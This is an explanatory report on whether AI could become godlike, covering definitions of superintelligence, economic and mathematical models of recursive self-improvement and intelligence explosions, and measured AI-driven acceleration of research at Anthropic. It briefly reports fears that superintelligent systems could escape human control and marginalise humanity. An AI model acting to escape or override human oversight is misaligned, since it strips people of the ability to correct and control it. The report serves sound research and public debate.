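# Could AI become godlike? Self-improvement, resource acquisition and the limits of superintelligence

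## What is meant by a godlike AI, and who expects one?

A godlike AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would have more power over the world than all of humanity combined and would be limited mainly by physics. Some researchers think today's AI systems could lead to something close to it within years, while others doubt that any amount of progress in AI would produce one. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same name for several very different machines.

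### From the ultraintelligent machine to "God-like AI"

The idea is much older than the phrase. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself, which could then do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Critics dispute that step because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

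The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), including Good's condition that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation also includes Good's prediction that someone would more likely than not build one before the year 2000. Good was not an alarmist about this, and he opened his abstract by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early.

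The usual meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts wisdom and social skills among those fields, as well as creative work in science. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than a single person at many others, such as holding a conversation in real time.

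Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

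These forms suit different jobs. Someone who searches the internet at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so the differences matter most at the start. He was confident that machines could go well past people, largely for reasons of hardware and copying. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, no skull limits how many of them a builder can connect, and anyone with one working digital mind can make another. (A fast component does not by itself make a fast thinker, so the ten million is no estimate of how much faster such a mind would think.)

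The religious vocabulary reached a wide public in April 2023, when the *Financial Times* published *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), which was briefly the most-read story on its website. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, complained that "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, was too bland a label for what the leading companies were trying to build. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it.

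A weakness of Hogarth's definition is that it sets no threshold for power. The only part that concerns power is transforming the world, which steam engines also did. He also used the phrase in two ways. He first used it as a better name for AGI, which he described as a computer able to perform any task that humans can. Later in the essay he contrasted a God-like AGI with one that is merely "human level".

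### Four claims under one name

Hogarth is hardly alone in this. Debates about godlike AI run together at least four claims:

1. AI will beat human experts at most intellectual tasks.
2. AI will match the research and industry of a whole civilisation.
3. AI will gain powers over the world that only physics seriously limits.
4. AI will know everything and be able to do anything.

The claim that AI can beat experts has the most evidence behind it. *From AGI to ASI*, by a Google DeepMind team (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), includes these examples in its list. AI systems have constructed a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. They have found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. They have also helped move a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming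 language to another in under two weeks. These results are impressive, but they come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work, and plenty of other expert work can't be checked that way.

Matching a civilisation requires much more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) defend a version of the claim that AI could do this. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They think progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computational biology advancing faster than particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Even if AI took over all research, that would not settle whether it could also match a civilisation's mines, factories and power stations.

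Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set the threshold for superintelligence somewhere between these two claims. Their system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, as many as in an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It would also need perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom's definition is easier to meet because it requires only that the AI far outperform the best individuals in practically every intellectual task. This report uses Bostrom's definition from here on.

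The word "godlike" applies to the claim about physics. People imagine such a machine performing feats such as curing ageing, rearranging matter at will with tiny robots, uploading human brains and building Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture most of a star's energy. Genewein and colleagues use the same examples to warn that AI could progress far beyond the human level and still would not be certain to achieve them.

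Hardly anyone claims that an AI could be literally omniscient or omnipotent. A superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", Genewein and colleagues write, because physics and computational complexity limit any intelligent system. Even AIXI, the field's theoretical ideal, falls short. It is a mathematical description of an agent that performs optimally across all environments a computer could simulate, but engineers can only approximate it because no computer can run it exactly.

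The stronger claims more or less imply the weaker ones, but not vice versa, so evidence for a weaker claim is not evidence for a stronger one. A machine that proves a famous theorem gives us no reason to think it could run a steel industry, and a machine that ran every steel industry might still be unable to override a single determined government. Some sceptics make the opposite mistake. They refute only the claim that a machine could know everything, which nobody was making, and treat the matter as closed.

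### Compute and the shapes of growth

Most arguments for and against godlike AI depend on claims about compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations, or in operations per second when they mean a machine's capacity.

Developers pay separately to train an AI model and to run it. During training, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Training happens largely before release and determines most of what the model can do. Running the trained model, called inference, takes further compute every time someone uses it. A company with more chips for inference can run more copies at once, or let each copy think for longer. Running costs have fallen fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) when OpenAI released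 it in late 2022, and by early 2025 a faster and better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

Changes this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, and the 500-fold drop in price is slightly less than three.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It has been improving roughly threefold a year, so a model that took 900 units of compute to train would need 300 a year later and 100 the year after that. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it counts better methods as if they were extra hardware.

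Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates: 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect electricity and other limits to slow growth sooner. They allow for the largest training runs to grow by another factor of 10,000 and algorithmic efficiency by another factor of 1,000, for a combined factor of ten million over a decade. The two figures measure slightly different things, but much of the thousandfold gap between them comes from different assumptions about how long present trends will last.

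The shape of the growth matters even more than the rate. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after a year. The first grows linearly, the second exponentially, and the third hyperbolically, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

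| | Start | 12 months | 18 months | 21 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles after one year, then after another half year, then a quarter. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, it doubles infinitely many times before the end of the second year. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An observer with only the figures for the start and month 12 could not tell the three quantities apart, which is one reason forecasters disagree so much about AI.

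Faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a singularity. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) cites Aghion, Jones and Jones, who distinguish two types of growth explosion. In "Type I", the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, while in "Type II", output becomes infinite in finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S long before the singularity, though they say nobody knows where the curve would bend.

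Growth in effective compute also doesn't determine how capable an AI becomes. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, a tenfold rise each year produces one step a year, so ability grows linearly. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between. They add that AI that speeds up AI research could in principle make the growth faster than exponential.

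### Two routes, and the trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

That last possibility, self-improvement, is the first of two routes by which people imagine an AI becoming godlike. AI does the research that makes AI better, and the better AI does more and better research. The second route is resource acquisition, an economic reinvestment loop in which AI does paid work and the money buys compute or machines that let AI do more work. Economists make a similar distinction. According to Cunningham's survey, Davidson and colleagues (2026) distinguish "technological" and "economic" feedback loops, and hold that growth turns explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. An AI could take both routes at once.

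The first route is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what the term means. Cunningham traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2007 applied it to a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The same month, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity gains compound. An Associated Press explainer in Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), found the same split among the leading companies, with some counting any contribution by AI to improving models and others counting only full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement began years ago by the looser definition but has not yet started by the stricter one.

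The loose reading is more practical, as long as the stronger ideas have their own names. In this report, recursive self-improvement therefore means any feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, even if humans still take part or progress doesn't speed up. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up through feedback alone, with no increase in human labour or compute. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, feedback-driven rise in AI capability to far beyond the human level. This report uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense, although Vinge used it to mean a point where our old models of the world stop working, and the economist William Nordhaus used it to mean a date when economic growth passes 20% a year.

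### The main camps

The boldest expectations come from people who think the first route leads quickly to the second. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pictured automated AI research producing "a small civilization of billions" of superintelligent systems. He expected them to solve robotics, start a period of explosive industrial growth and probably give their owners a decisive military advantage. His forecast goes well beyond the claim about experts and some way towards the claim about physics.

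A larger and more cautious camp thinks that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments are not ready for one. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, gave this warning in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026 with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, they argue, and automating it could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can run as many parallel copies. Years of progress might then take months or less. They want governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects.

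The signatories fear that superintelligent systems could permanently escape human control and marginalise humanity, though an AI could do that and still be far from godlike. Olson (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, that they also call an intelligence explosion far from certain and say that limited compute, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent it. Some of them had already predicted when AI research would be automated. Lermen (2026) records that Pachocki predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Clark gave a 60% chance to AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both men work for companies trying to build such systems, so they know the work unusually well but also have an obvious stake in it.

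Doubters give different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in 2025 that we think of AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues take this to mean that its impact will be no larger than that of the internet or smartphones and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether an intelligence explosion could sustain the growth it needs. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objects to the whole project of building godlike AI and has urged developers to build systems with a well-defined scope instead. In 2023 her Distributed AI Research Institute dismissed existentially dangerous God-like AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital.

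In September 2026, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave the Associated Press a more technical reason for doubt. He said that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor gains without big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the AP that companies are now much closer to those leaps. He pointed to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does, and said that trying to make that research fully autonomous is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

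## When would self-improvement run away, and when would it fizzle out?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes five steps:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any human can, and so a better machine than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.
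5. Machine intelligence will therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

The gap lies between steps 4 and 5, because each machine might design a better one while the improvements keep shrinking. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising in that series but never get more than about 21% above where it began. Shrinking gains are plausible because earlier machines will already have made the easy improvements.

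### Two attempts to fill the gap

Chalmers fills the gap with a premise he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At 10% a generation, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence, so showing that the gains must eventually shrink doesn't refute his argument.

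Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin, though. He observes that a fairly small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that it is no evidence about later generations. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers.

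In a later reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on this thesis. He passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly points out that teachers have always taught teachers without causing runaway improvement. A defender of Good can answer that the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve, and that AI designers don't have to work with human brains. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about brains and AI that isn't among Good's five steps.

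Bostrom's attempt, in his book *Superintelligence*, is a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true almost by definition, so the speed of growth depends on how the two quantities change as the system improves. Bostrom thought they would probably change in a way that favours a quick transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he called this transition "fast" if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries.

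If the AI does the improving, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the speed at which intelligence rises (dI/dt) is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic. Thorstad notes that, with Bostrom's numbers, hyperbolic growth raises intelligence a thousandfold in just under 18 months and to infinity at month 18.

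Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall, based on the history of computing. He supposed that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. That would mean recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to a system's intelligence. But the effort did not stay constant. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that each doubling of chip capacity took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

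### The standard model

Economists have a more useful version of the same idea, with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. Several recent models of AI progress start from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, as Toby Ord (2026) of Oxford University explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

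In the AI version, A is efficiency, the amount of AI work that a unit of compute yields. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols matter most.

λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Real researchers chase the same ideas and have to coordinate, so λ is normally lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the staff raises the speed of progress by only 52%.

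β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year for ever. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve by 29%. With only human researchers, progress therefore slows down unless the research workforce keeps growing.

AI changes where the labour comes from. If AI can do all the research, the amount of research labour equals the compute available for it, C, multiplied by the work that each unit of compute yields, A. Putting L = C·A into the equation gives:

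dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which we can call k. The equation then becomes:

dA/dt = k A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

A doubling of efficiency now doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. But it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. The loop speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if p is above 1. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, each doubling takes longer than the last.

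The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and they equal λ/β. To see why, suppose that research effort doubles at regular intervals, so that the cumulative total eventually doubles at the same pace. Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. Growth settles at a steady rate when these effects cancel out, which happens when efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining when the returns to research are above 1, which is equivalent to λ being greater than β and to p being above 1.

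Bostrom's two cases fit this model. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1, so p = 1. Recalcitrance falling as 1/I corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so p = 2. His explosive case therefore assumes that extra researchers never duplicate one another's work and that every percentage gain is as easy to find as the last, and few people would accept either assumption when it is stated plainly.

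The model is limited because A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord points out that it describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become faster or more numerous but no cleverer. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The model also assumes that AI can do all the research work and that research needs no other inputs, such as extra compute for experiments.

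### A worked example

Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of ln 2 (about 0.69) per year, so it roughly doubles in the first year. Let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The returns to research are then 1.2, and p = 1.1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, or 2^(−0.1) = 0.93 times here. The first doubling takes 0.97 years, the second 0.90 and the third 0.84. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings take a finite total of 1/(k(p − 1)) = 1/(0.693 × 0.1), or 14.4 years, at which point the curve reaches infinity.

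A larger gap between λ and β brings the date much closer. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3, p is 1.5 and the curve diverges after 2.9 years. If instead λ stays at 0.6 and β rises to 0.7, p is 0.9 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes 1.9 years.

| p | Efficiency after 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 3.7 | 20 | 194 | never |
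| 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 4.4 | 70 | 135,000 | after 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | – | – | after 2.9 years |

For the first two years, the curve that runs away (p = 1.1) looks much like the curve that fizzles out (p = 0.9). Even on the curve that fizzles out, efficiency has risen about a thousandfold by the time the other curve reaches infinity.

Suppose instead that efficiency can't rise more than a millionfold. The p = 1.1 curve reaches that limit in 10.8 years, the exponential curve in 20 and the p = 0.9 curve in 43. All three loops end at the same level of efficiency, and p determines only how long they take, which still matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare.

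### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the standard model, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a side effect of raising A to a power. He considers a slightly different equation:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every date.

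This is because the time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it takes to grow by each successive unit, and those times shrink as growth speeds up. If dA/dt is proportional to A^1.1, they shrink quickly enough that the sum is finite. If dA/dt is A log A, they shrink too slowly, and the sum is infinite.

An equation like this could describe real research. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because researchers learn a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation because it has no mathematical singularity. But within this type of equation, there is only a narrow range in which growth is faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, and a little duplicated effort would push the loop out of that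 range.

The middle ground becomes much wider once we consider how long each round of self-improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI became a better researcher the moment it had a good idea. In practice, someone has to design, train and test the next system, which can take months. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the total by that date is also finite, and there is no singularity, though growth can still be extremely fast.

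Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and that the improvements add up without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. Their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly quicker, the total is about 100 years, and a singularity occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

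In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a self-improvement loop that would run away. If AIs that do research keep doubling the speed of computers, and run on those faster computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and there is a singularity after four years. This happens only if the time for each doubling keeps shrinking towards zero.

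Ord thinks that is very unlikely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, but he expects repeated rewrites to yield little unless the model also improves. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten all these times without bringing them close to zero.

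A minimum time per round would rule out the singularity in Solomonoff's example but leave most of the explosion in place. Suppose no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round lasts one month. From then on, growth is exponential again, with speed doubling every month and so increasing 4,096-fold each year.

Ord sketches a similar course for AI as a whole. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times stop falling, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually it levels off. An observer partway through could easily mistake the acceleration for a coming singularity. Ord shows that if some measure of AI grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after,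 a steady continuation of that pattern wouldn't produce a singularity, even though the standard model would suggest one.

### What chess tells us about intelligence

So far A has been efficiency, and greater efficiency need not make a machine much more intelligent. In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used this difference to argue against the intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The first post was *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, and the second contained his argument about chess.

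Elo ratings predict chess results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the available points in their games. For more than 30 years, the hardware and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, yet the best programs' ratings rose nearly linearly, by about 50 points a year. Felten suggested that designing machines may be like playing chess, so that exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence bring only linear improvements in its designs. Intelligence would then rise at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a time T, it would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

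Thorstad extends the argument to other fields by citing Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that exponential increases in compute had brought only linear gains in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, as well as in chess. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, he adds, the growth in the number of transistors on the best chips would mean that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and anyone who believes that has to explain what "intelligent" means.

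One objection is that the straight line depends on the scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten considers an alternative rating called ExpElo, the exponential of the Elo rating. It makes the same predictions, but on this scale chess programs have improved exponentially. Felten prefers Elo because chess players chose it. The US Chess Federation, for example, divides players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide. Ord disagrees, arguing that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths on this measure gives the odds that one will beat the other.

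Neither scale settles whether there will be an explosion. Felten calls the curve T log T barely more than linear, but exponentiating it, as he does with Elo, gives roughly T^T, which grows faster than any exponential, although the machine and its abilities are the same. But Ord shows that the test for a singularity has the same result on either scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm. If Felten's rule is right, it therefore rules out a singularity. However, the rule was a conjecture, and he said that we can't know whether machine design works like chess.

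Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. When the system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate on those tasks has only risen to 100%, and it may still be hopeless at everything else.

Felten also argued that chess programs would soon stop improving, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600, when Google DeepMind's AlphaZero was at perhaps 3500 and would have scored about 36% against a perfect opponent. This is good evidence that improvement can reach a limit, but poor evidence that the limit will be near human ability, since chess programs far surpassed every human champion before they approached perfect play. Chalmers argues more generally that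 it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence.

### How far could a loop climb before it levelled off?

Thorstad argues against the view that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even a quantity that doubles every two years needs 20. He holds that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that showing very fast growth is possible or has happened for a while isn't enough.

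Felten uses world population as a cautionary example. It grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated in 1960 that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. It didn't, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. But population growth accelerated for a very long time before that trend ended, which counts against Felten's claim that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out in a comment on Felten's opening post that the annual growth rate of the human population rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%.

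Most feedback loops stop much sooner. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* includes a parable about a manufacturer that puts its profits into research, becomes more efficient, earns higher profits and ends up supplying the whole planet. Real companies don't grow like this, because a dollar of research often returns less than a dollar. If a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% cheaper, it saves $300,000 a year and takes more than 16 years to recoup the cost. The same thing happens in AI if β is greater than λ.

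Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Using AI researchers wouldn't help, he says, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, whoever does the research. Even a slight decline in productivity would become severe after many rounds of self-improvement.

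Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't show that the loop would slow down. The standard model already includes this problem as β, and the outcome depends on whether β is greater than λ. In Thorstad's own example, the capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or some 21 times. Over the same period, the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold, which is only a little over four doublings. So each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. Ideas became far harder to find, but the returns to research were still well above one. This shows that a loop can accelerate even as research productivity falls, though it doesn't tell us the returns to AI software research, and chips also need factories that take years to build.

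Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a runaway. Thorstad takes an example from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. A single slow step, such as building a factory or waiting for a training run to finish, could hold up everything else. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that AI research might then go at twice its present pace for several years, or that self-improvement might only keep the present pace going for longer.

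But a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous. Ord uses the same figure to show why the absence of a singularity is little comfort, because each year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only pace, even if progress never accelerated again.

Physical limits mean that any self-improvement loop will level off eventually, and it could do so well before it reaches them. Ord lists several possible reasons. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what some other design could achieve with the same compute. Some skills might need training data that nobody has recorded. The first AI in the series might also have flaws that its successors can't escape. He warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in a perfectly rational machine. This seems to me the part of the sceptical case that matters most for godlike AI, because an explosion could happen and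 still stop far below that level.

Measuring λ and β today can only partly settle whether a loop would run away or fizzle out. Ord points out that returns over one stretch of progress don't determine later returns, so a loop that starts out slowing down could still take off, and one that starts out accelerating could stall. Near the threshold, the outcome is also very sensitive to small differences in these values. In the worked example, raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 turned a runaway into a slowdown, and Ord describes the measurements researchers can make as rough and noisy.

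## Is AI now speeding up its own development enough to run away?

There is fairly strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up can keep growing through feedback alone. For most of its history, the debate about self-improvement lacked measurements from inside AI companies. Companies now publish some, and in 2026 an outside group spent eleven weeks examining one company's records.

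### What Anthropic reports about itself

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. By May 2026, its AI model Claude was writing 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the share at under 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

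Researchers do much besides programming, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Staff surveys give higher numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, according to the documentation for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. But people judge their own speed badly. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, and concluded that the results were little evidence of the overall risk. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

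All these figures describe how people work. A company could write eight times as much code without improving its models any faster, if the extra code did little for the models or if each improvement had become harder to find.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried to measure the progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

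Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Between March 2024 and October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at a fairly steady rate. Since then they have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

That interval depends on one way of analysing the data. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times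 would not be surprising.

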